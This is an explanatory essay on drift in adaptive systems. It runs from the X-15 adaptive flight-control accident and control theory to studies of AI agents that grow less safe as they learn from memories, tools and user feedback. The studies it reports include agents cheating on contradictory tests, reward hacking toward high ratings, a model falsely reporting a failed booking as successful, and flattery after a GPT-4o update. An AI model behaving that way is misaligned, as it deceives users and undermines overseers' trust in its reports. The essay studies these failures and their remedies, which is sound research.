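The method depended on detecting the oscillation. On a ground simulator with the real control hardware, slack in the mechanism sometimes hid it. NASA reports that when little was moving, the gains "drifted to supercritical values", and the pilot's controls shook once a movement was large enough to take up the slack. Engineers largely cured the shaking by slowing the servos and making the gain drop faster. The heating controller had a similar problem in summer, when its own actions were too small to show that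 its estimate was wrong.

The system then flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better for flights outside the atmosphere than the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft. But on two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past its safe level.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that one minute after launch, arcing from an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Adams was using an attitude display in a rarely used mode, and his control movements suggest he read it as if it were in its normal mode. The aircraft went into a spin.

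Adams came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed, 26 degrees a second. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. But they trace the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, and say that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of trouble. In NASA's slightly different 1971 account of the last seconds, the saturated system could no longer control or damp the aircraft's motion, which continued until it exceeded the structure's limits.

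In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise attribute the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) write that the accident was the only one up to that time to kill crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. It shows that a system which adjusts itself by monitoring one warning sign can fail badly when something else hides that sign. It is a poor example of slow drift, though, because the final failure took seconds.

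### When the model leaves something out

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the problem went well beyond one aircraft. The stability proofs for the adaptive methods then in use assumed that the designer's equations had the right form. But real systems have fast effects that the equations leave out, and disturbances that nobody can measure. Rohrs and colleagues found that a persistent disturbance, even a constant one, could make the gain grow without limit until the omitted effects made the system unstable.

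For example, suppose a heater adds k degrees an hour for every degree a room is below its target, while a draught removes half a degree an hour. The two balance when the room is 0.5/k degrees below its target. If k starts at 0.5, the room settles one degree too cold. Now suppose the controller learns by raising k every hour by 0.01 times the square of the shortfall. The shortfall never reaches zero, so k never stops rising. After about five days k reaches 1 and the shortfall has halved, which looks like successful learning.

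The room temperature stays stable for k below 2 if the radiators respond immediately, but only for k below 1 if they take an extra hour to warm up and the designer hasn't accounted for the delay. At k = 1.5, with an immediate response, a deviation of one degree from the settled temperature becomes half a degree in the other direction, then a quarter of a degree back in the first, and so on. With the delay, the deviations are 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6 degrees, and the swings keep growing.

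The result was controversial. When a journal published Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), an editor wrote in a note that the paper had caused years of discussion among control researchers, and the journal added a commentary by Karl Åström.

Learning slowly does not remove the danger. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) studied an instability that appears as a slow drift and does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. They point out that small delays in the system can violate a condition the earlier proofs relied on.

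Delay can also stop varied heating from giving a correct estimate. Suppose the heater alternates between one hour on and one hour off, and the radiators pass on its heat an hour late. The room then gets no warming while the heater is on. The learning rule from the summer example makes no change while u is zero, so it learns only from the hours when the heater is on, and q falls towards zero, as if the heater had no effect. With 12 hours on and 12 off, only the first hour of each heating period is misleading, and the best fit is 1.83, close to the true value. The heating therefore has to vary slowly enough that the delay doesn't matter, so the designer needs to know roughly how long the delay is.

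### What later theory repaired

*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* distinguishes five ways an adaptive controller can become unstable, including parameter drift. It then modifies the controller and gives conditions that prevent all five. Under these conditions, the system's state is guaranteed to stay within limits if it starts anywhere within a large region. The guarantee covers a particular class of simple systems with bounded disturbances and some fast effects left out of the model.

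One common modification, leakage, constantly pulls a parameter towards a value the designer has chosen. In the summer example, adding 0.01 × (1 − q) to the rule pulls q towards 1, and q ends the summer at about 1.1 instead of 10. Pulling q towards 2 would leave it at 2.1, very close to the correct value of 2, but designers usually use a learning controller because they don't know the correct value in advance.

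By the mid-1980s theorists had extended the stability proofs to cover bounded disturbances. The proofs typically assume that the designer knows the form of the equations and is missing only some of the numbers in them. The designer must also know a limit on the disturbance to set a dead zone, or a range that contains the true value to set a cap. Some later designs do without these limits and need only the direction in which each input acts, though they still require a control law that would work if all the unknown numbers were known. The proofs usually show that nothing grows without limit, but the estimates can still be wrong.

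In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked how a controller based on this theory would have handled the 1967 flight. They had no flight recordings, so they simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and spun much as the real one had, but it never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did. With the newer controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre.

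The evidence from Dydek and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The new controller's equations use the known limits of the control surfaces and include a term for lost effectiveness, the same fault the researchers simulated. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic stand-in, so it could not show whether a better controller would have saved an aircraft whose pilot was misreading his display.

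### From one parameter to billions

The summer controller uses gradient descent on the squared prediction error, which moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Training a large neural network usually works on the same principle, but with billions of parameters instead of one. Recent data may barely constrain some combinations of those parameters, and small, consistent errors in the data can then push them a long way without making the network perform any worse on that data. Control engineers who use small neural networks inside adaptive controllers face the same problem, and they add caps, dead zones or leakage to stop the parameters growing without limit.

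The system's own actions can also thin out the data it needs, as happened with the summer controller and with Cursor's Tab model.

The heating company can easily defend against this by keeping last winter's records and testing every new version on them. At half power the true warming is one degree an hour, but the prediction with q = 10 is five. A single hour of winter data would make that error obvious, while months of summer data would never reveal it. The same defence works for a neural network if the company has kept data from the conditions that matter.

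The proofs are harder to transfer to neural networks. The heating problem has a true value of q, so "too high" has a clear meaning, and a cap on q directly limits the heating error. A neural network generally has no single correct setting, because many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model predicts the warming as p × r × u, with two parameters where one would do. Setting p = 1 and r = 2 gives exactly the same predictions as p = 100 and r = 0.02, so no amount of varied heating could distinguish them. But if r rises by 0.1, the predicted warming at full power goes from 2 degrees to 2.1 in the first case and from 2 degrees to 12 in the second.

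Limiting how far parameters can move therefore guarantees little unless someone works out what behaviour the limit allows. Certified regions are meant to do this.

The same redundancy limits persistent excitation. To identify every parameter of a 9-billion-parameter model, the data would have to vary in at least 9 billion independent ways, and even then some combinations of parameters would remain undetermined. A company that wants intended behaviour needs data on the situations its specification covers, including the rare ones, rather than the true parameters.

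Stability is also a weaker goal for a language model than for an aircraft. Keeping an aircraft's motion within the right limits achieves much of what its designers wanted, but a language model can still give dangerous advice when every parameter is within limits.

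## Drift measured in AI agents that learn from experience

A language-model agent can become more likely to do harm even when it learns only from harmless work. Researchers test for this by giving the agent the same dangerous requests before and after it learns, with the earlier version as the reference version. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the broadest set of such tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and call the problem misevolution. They tested agents that could change their parameters, memory, tools or workflow (how an agent arranges calls to a model and combines the answers).

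| What changed | How the agent learned | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a coding model | Solved programming tasks it had written | Refusals to write malicious software | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Parameters of a computer-use agent | Practised on automatically generated tasks | Unsafe completions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Three rounds of work on 50 programming problems | Refusals to write malicious software | 99.4% | 54.4% |
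| Workflow of a coding system | 20 rounds of redesign | Refusals to write malicious software | 36.3% | 5.6% |

All four systems also got better at their ordinary work, so a check of task performance alone would have passed all of these changes. The tool tests had no comparable baseline.

### Training that wears away refusals

The coding model in the first row learned through Absolute Zero, a method in which one model writes and solves programming tasks, a program checks the answers, and training rewards the correct ones. Shao and colleagues compared published versions of four models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, from before and after this training. The share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, tested every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

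Shao and colleagues suspect that a model's original safety training can be shallow, so that later training aimed at solving tasks easily overwrites it. The 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote its own training tasks, which contained nothing harmful, so it did not learn from bad examples. When the researchers retrained the original model to imitate its correct solutions, without the rewards, its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%. The original method had lowered it to 63.5%. The training method therefore matters, but neither finding shows whether the new training overwrote the model's restraints or strengthened a general habit of answering whatever it is asked.

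The computer-use agent, SEAgent, has 7 billion parameters and operates a desktop by clicking and typing. It refused to put a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare people on social media before training, but did so afterwards. Shao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness, but they checked the cause only in Absolute Zero. The overall rise in unsafe completions was measured on 140 test cases in ten categories, scored by fixed rules. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep out bots. These category figures are rough because each category has an average of only 14 cases.

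SEAgent had also become more competent, with its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rising from 13.0% to 40.5%. An agent that completes more tasks will also complete more dangerous ones. Competence is probably not the whole explanation, though, because a second measure also got worse in most categories. For that measure, GPT-4o judged whether the agent intended to do something unsafe.

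### Memories of finished work

SE-Agent, the coding agent in the third row, used a model whose 480 billion parameters stayed fixed. The agent worked on real programming problems and summarised the strategies that had succeeded. Shao and colleagues then showed the model these summaries along with each of 160 requests for malicious software. Refusals fell from 159 to 87, and successfully completed requests rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successes.

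The prompts used before and after learning differed in more than the memories. The first only called the model a helpful coding assistant, while the second also said it could use its strategies and memories to help complete the task. Some of the fall in refusals may come from that encouragement. Such details can matter a great deal. In two other experiments by Shao and colleagues, the same model refused 36.3% and 46.3% of the same requests before it had learned anything.

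Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a better-controlled test. They gave seven models memories of harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. All seven then carried out more harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. To find out whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same average length. On 100 harmful browser tasks, the share carried out was:

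| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters. The control isn't perfect, because the extra instructions elaborated on the original ones and could include further constraints. On the household tasks, the extra instructions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from a starting 30.1% to 26.8%.

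Zhao and colleagues think the memories make an agent more likely to act because they describe how to finish tasks and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made agents less safe, which is consistent with this explanation. But three annotators who reviewed the cases in which an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour also found a less worrying cause. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its output properly. Those agents had looked safe earlier because they couldn't produce a usable plan.

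In the household tests, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose sharply within the first few dozen tasks and then levelled off, without returning to its starting point. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks with one model, the share rose from about 52% to about 55%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested eight designs for an agent's memory in simulated office work and likewise reports that the risk grows as harmless memories accumulate.

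### Lessons applied in the wrong place

Suppose a user tells an agent that it can delete some old files without asking for confirmation, and the agent saves the note "Do not ask for confirmation." The user gave permission for one minor task, but the note applies to everything the agent later does for that user. If 80% of those later tasks require confirmation, an agent that follows the note literally will fail to ask in all of them. It would avoid these errors if the note limited the permission to deleting the old files.

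This mistake happens when the agent writes the note. An agent can also record what the user said accurately and then apply it too widely. To tell the two apart, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave some agents their own notes and others the raw transcript of the original conversation. The transcript keeps the original context, so any unsafe action based on it must come from how the model uses it.

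The notes came from 20 minor coding chores in which the user objected, in one of six wordings, to being asked for confirmation. The agents then faced 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing where a payment goes. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The notes did as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding ones. With raw transcripts instead of notes, the rates were 10% to 60%, so agents make both mistakes, and writing the note usually makes things worse.

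This explanation for drift in agents has the strongest experimental support, because the researchers changed only the memory and chose later tasks to which it plainly did not apply. It also covers drift unrelated to dangerous requests. After users described being hurt by feedback that missed errors, Opus 4.7 stored notes about being rigorous. It then reported non-existent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

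In another experiment, agents updated ten outdated software tests, which was appropriate because the code was correct. They then worked on 348 problems whose tests contradicted the written requirements, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Notes from updating the outdated tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%.

### Refunds and high ratings

Agents can also learn shortcuts from approval. A customer-service agent may notice that refunds go with high ratings and start offering refunds to people who only asked about the returns policy. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent repeats whatever has scored well, even when doing so defeats the purpose of the score. Training on approval can have a similar effect, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

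One test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw records of three successes and three failures before answering a new request. Without the records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With them, the models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average. In one medical case, the records suggested that patients preferred reassurance to being sent to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and recommended deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with the same injury to call an ambulance, reasoning that the poor ratings for hospital referrals probably came from people who had not needed to go.

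Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses. Human experts reviewed one full run and disagreed with its judgments on at most two of the 40 cases for any model. In that run, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 14 unsafe responses from GPT-5 and 39 of its own.

Because the researchers wrote the records, this experiment isolates how an agent uses misleading experience but doesn't show that an agent would collect such experience by itself. To test that, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the customers and the agent. The agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds, then abruptly became unsafe by round 60. The logs show that it had just granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. The timing makes the refund a plausible cause, but confirming it would take a second run without that refund. The simulated customers' feedback may also have been unusually misleading,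 because under the rating prompt that Shao and colleagues published, only a seller who lies about the product gets a high score.

The heating company could produce the same effect by storing which actions residents rate highly. If a resident gives five stars on an evening when the living room is at 25 degrees, the controller may record that high temperatures lead to five stars.

### Tools and workflows

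Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write and store a tool to unpack an ordinary archive file, then later be given an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Some tools were insecure from the start, while in other cases the agent left out a necessary check when using a sound tool. The study had no comparison group that wrote a new tool for each second task, so it's hard to know how much of the 65.5% comes from reuse and how much from models writing insecure code in general.

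They also asked agents to turn 371 software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. Even the best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. This is a serious weakness in any agent that looks for new tools online, but it isn't drift, because the agents had not learned anything beforehand.

The workflow result may have a simpler cause than learned bad habits. The system began with a single call to a model. After 20 rounds of redesign, it made three attempts at each request and chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that it tended to choose the more detailed answer, which is rarely a refusal. If each attempt is a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the system refuses only when all three attempts do, it will refuse 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The close match is partly luck, because attempts at the same request are not independent, but a harmless-looking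 selection step could account for most of the fall in refusals.

### Newer models and better results

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory test on 11 newer models, again with 40 cases. In customer service, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe responses without memories, but gave them in all ten cases with memories. Nine of the other models reached unsafe response rates of 90% or more. In sales, most models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases even without memories, so learning accounts for less of the final rate there.

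Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in the 40 cases, with or without memories, but it did worse on other tests. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless tasks made it less safe on all three of their benchmarks, and in the tool test it reused stored tools unsafely in 40% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also had mixed results. Notes that led Opus 4.8 to cheat barely affected Fable 5, but notes about rigour led it to report nonexistent flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments.

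Outdated notes can mislead small models more than larger ones. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), models had an outdated note and a tool that gave the correct value. The note lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters by 18 points but had almost no effect on models with 1.7 to 8 billion. When the researchers made the note look newer than it was, the larger models began to rely on it too.

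Learning sometimes makes agents safer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They were built with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an agent edit the file containing its core instructions. The researchers then took the file that one agent had rewritten, gave it to four models and tried 30 attacks that used instructions hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on the weakest model and by one to three on each of the others. The agents had read a lot about security on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. This was a small test of one kind of attack, but it suggests that whether drift makes an agent safer depends heavily on what the agent learns from.

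### Separating learning from chance

An agent given the same request twice may refuse once and comply once, so a difference between tests before and after learning may be due to chance rather than drift. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Shao and colleagues in *SEABench*, and instead pair each learning agent with a second agent that uses the same model and faces the same tasks but cannot learn. The agents worked as personal assistants with a fictional person's emails, calendar and finances. The learning agents could revise their instructions, memory or tools. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

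Learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. The zero is largely due to the test design, because an automated search rewrote the tasks up to five times to find versions that only the learning agent failed. The search shows that such failures exist and what they look like. In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when someone asked it to.

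A fairer comparison uses all 3,435 versions of the tests that the search tried. Learning agents failed 1,105 of them (32.2%) and their twins failed 833 (24.3%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242, so learning caused about twice as many failures as it prevented. The tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, so neither rate measures how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

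The other experiments have the same limitation. They use simulated customers, payments and households, and most use a language model to judge whether behaviour is unsafe. They show that harmless experience can make agents less safe across many models and several kinds of memory, but a company can't use them to predict how much its own agents will drift in a year.

### What the remedies recovered

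Shao and colleagues tried a light remedy for most of the problems they found. In one Absolute Zero model, the share of safe responses had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. Further training on 1,000 pairs of safety examples raised the share to 62.75%, recovering 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points lost.

Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost. The agent still solved 60% of its programming problems. A similar instruction cut unsafe responses in the ratings experiment from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the redesigned workflow, an instruction to avoid unsafe answers when choosing among attempts raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

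Reminders worked best against hidden malicious code, where the model mainly needed prompting to check for it. The best model's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0%. Among the newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate on this test from 86% to 3% but barely changed the rates of some other models. In the memory test, a reminder eliminated all of GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but none in customer service.

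Agents can also store memories of refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that storing these memories largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. *Membrane* (2026) avoided that trade-off by giving a safety memory to a separate model that screens requests. The memory cut wrongful refusals by more than 40% on two sets of harmless requests, and the screening model blocked almost the same share of harmful requests with it (89.7%) as without it (89.5%).

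Another approach is to monitor the agent without changing it. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. In a test with Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those caused by tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool it calls is flawed. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes a check on the memories an agent retrieves, run before the agent responds. The check detected 97% and 98% of memory-related violations in two sets of tests.

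Reading the notes is a limited check on an agent's safety. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes, and it judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. The breadth of the notes, however, did not reliably predict how often agents acted unsafely. A company could delete suspect notes or restore an earlier version of the memory, but the agent would keep learning and might pick up the same lesson again. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning.

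## Choosing and restricting the data

Agents can drift after learning from ordinary work, so a company that wants to prevent drift will naturally start with the data. For the heating controller, it has to decide which homes to collect data from, which events to log, what to count as success, what to filter out and how to mix old data with new. A poor choice on any of these can distort the controller's behaviour even when every reading is accurate.

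### Five choices in the heating example

Suppose only owners who opt in send data, and all of them live in insulated houses. The controller estimates from their records that a, the rate of heat loss, is 0.025. On a night when it is 0 degrees outside, it predicts that a room at 20 degrees will be at 18.1 after four hours without heating, so it turns the heater off for four hours. In an uninsulated house, where a is 0.05, the room falls to 16.3. The validation data come from the same owners, so the update check does not detect the error.

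The company can correct for uneven participation by reweighting, but only if it has some data from every kind of home. For example, if half of all homes are uninsulated but only a tenth of the reporting homes are, it can count each reporting uninsulated home nine times.

Residents may be uncomfortable even when they don't adjust the thermostat. Suppose that 40% of residents feel cold at 17 degrees, but only one in twenty of those changes the setting. There would then be a manual change in 2% of the hours at 17 degrees, and a controller that treats the remaining hours as comfortable would wrongly estimate that 17 degrees suits 98% of people.

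Treating silence as rejection also causes errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method for training code suggestions. This version records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion can be recorded as rejected while the programmer is still reading it. The heating company would do better to leave silent hours out of the data and ask a random sample of residents whether they are cold.

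Whether the controller counts as successful depends partly on when the company asks residents to rate it. A resident may prefer 22 degrees to 20 when asked in the evening, but prefer 20 after seeing the bill.

Filtering can remove the cases that matter most. If the company deletes every hour in which a room warms by more than 3 degrees, assuming the sensor is faulty, it also deletes valid data from small flats that heat up quickly. The remaining data over-represents houses that warm slowly, so a model shared by all homes underestimates how fast the flats warm up and overheats them.

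Mixing in older records, a method called replay, protects against catastrophic forgetting. But if the model has a single value of a for all homes, training on equal amounts of data from insulated and uninsulated houses gives 0.0375, which is wrong for both. Replay works better if the model also receives an input that distinguishes the two kinds of house. The old records must also still be accurate, because a house insulated in spring would appear leaky in last winter's data.

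### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how a badly weighted success signal can affect the behaviour of a widely used system. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

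OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based approach that Cursor uses, but it combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users.

The votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the vote signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

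Some invented numbers show how training can start to produce flattery without anyone deliberately rewarding it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

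The live comparison was also weak because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win votes by flattery would therefore tend to do well in the comparison too. As with validation data, an update check is much more informative if it relies on evidence that was not used in training.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce nine new versions in the two days OpenAI spent monitoring this release.

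In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised changes to training and more control for users over the model's personality. The later account added changes to the release process:

- problems of behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception, can block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative
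- tests for sycophancy become part of the release process
- hands-on testing counts for more, and some users may opt in to an earlier trial phase
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which did not publish the weights of its reward signals or results with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes. It is much clearer that the tests failed than what exactly in training caused the sycophancy.

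### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor continuously trains its coding model, Composer, on people's reactions. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain, because an exploit of the scoring rule that would only raise the model's score in a simulation gets in the way of a real person's work, and that person may complain.

The argument fits some kinds of failure better than others. A programmer will probably notice code that doesn't run, but many of the people who saw the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it. Jackson and colleagues do say that their argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want.

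Composer's history shows why the condition matters. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to a program, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

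In live comparisons, the resulting version of Composer did better on the measures Cursor chose. Its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are better signs of usefulness than a vote, because keeping an edit has consequences for the programmer. But they can't reveal a security flaw that nobody has found.

Cursor also has a reason to avoid old data. Jackson and colleagues say that training on actions taken by earlier versions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company that wants to replay approved examples in such a system may need to train on them separately, as examples to imitate.

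### Improving the score by changing the users

A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs change the data it later receives. The heating controller creates one whenever it keeps a house warm and then learns from how people behave in the warm house. This can be harmless, but it means the system can improve its score either by serving people better or by changing which people it serves and what they do.

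Suppose the company judges a controller by the average number of manual changes per home each week. In 1,000 homes, 900 households make one change and 100 make eleven, an average of two. If the controller annoys those 100 households so much that they leave the scheme, the average falls to one, which counts as an improvement even though no home has become more comfortable.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test for this kind of incentive. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. The intended answer is 0 for both, which gives an expected squared error of 2 if each number has a variance of 1. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly 0 at the next step. A learner that always predicts slightly over 0.5 for that number adds about 0.25 to its error there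 but removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

Learners passed the test under ordinary training, because it adjusted each prediction only to reduce the current error. They often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Selecting on later results favoured learners that had made their own later predictions easier. The heating company would do something similar if it ran several versions for a month and kept the one with the fewest manual changes.

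Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own changes. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation, where selection produced faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

Language models can also learn to exploit particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on votes from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, some users gave good ratings to a chatbot therapist that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving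 the other 98% appropriate advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between that model and the original. The users were simulated, and their descriptions included hints about who was gullible, although the effect persisted without those hints. The experiments therefore don't measure how often this happens with real people, but they show why an average over all users is a poor safeguard. The heating company's equivalent would be a controller that saves fuel only in homes where nobody complains.

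Williams and colleagues then tried filtering and replay. For filtering, they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to talking users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. For replay, they mixed in established safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a company relying on those scores would have believed the remedy had worked.

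### Limiting each home's influence

Filtering removes data that someone can recognise as bad, and replay reduces forgetting. Neither works well against readings that look plausible but are wrong, whether from a fault or deliberate falsification. To guard against these, a company can limit how much any one device affects the update.

Clipping sets a maximum size for each contribution. If each home proposes a change to *a* and the limit is 0.005, a proposal of 0.098 counts as 0.005. (A dead zone instead ignores small errors.) Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with one that extreme values can't easily move, such as the median (the middle value when the proposals are in order). The table compares the methods in two groups of five homes.

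| Proposed changes to a | Ordinary average | Average after clipping | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002, 0.001, 0, −0.001, 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.0014 | 0.001 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0 |

A faulty sensor produced the 0.098 in the top row, and both methods remove most of its effect. The two large proposals in the bottom row come from uninsulated homes and are correct, but the median gives them no weight. Neither method distinguishes a rare fault from a rare but real need, so a company that uses either one should check the results separately for each kind of home.

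Clipping also works per device, so somebody who controls fifty devices gets fifty contributions. The median fails once bad devices are in the majority.

Differential privacy has a different purpose. It limits what anyone can learn about a single home from the finished update. For every possible set of results, it requires that

probability with the home's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, including a home can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

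To achieve this, the company clips each contribution, sums them and adds random noise. If the limit is 0.005, one home can change the total by at most that much, and noise of about the same size from a suitable distribution gives ε = 1. Averaging over 1,000 homes reduces the noise to about 0.000005.

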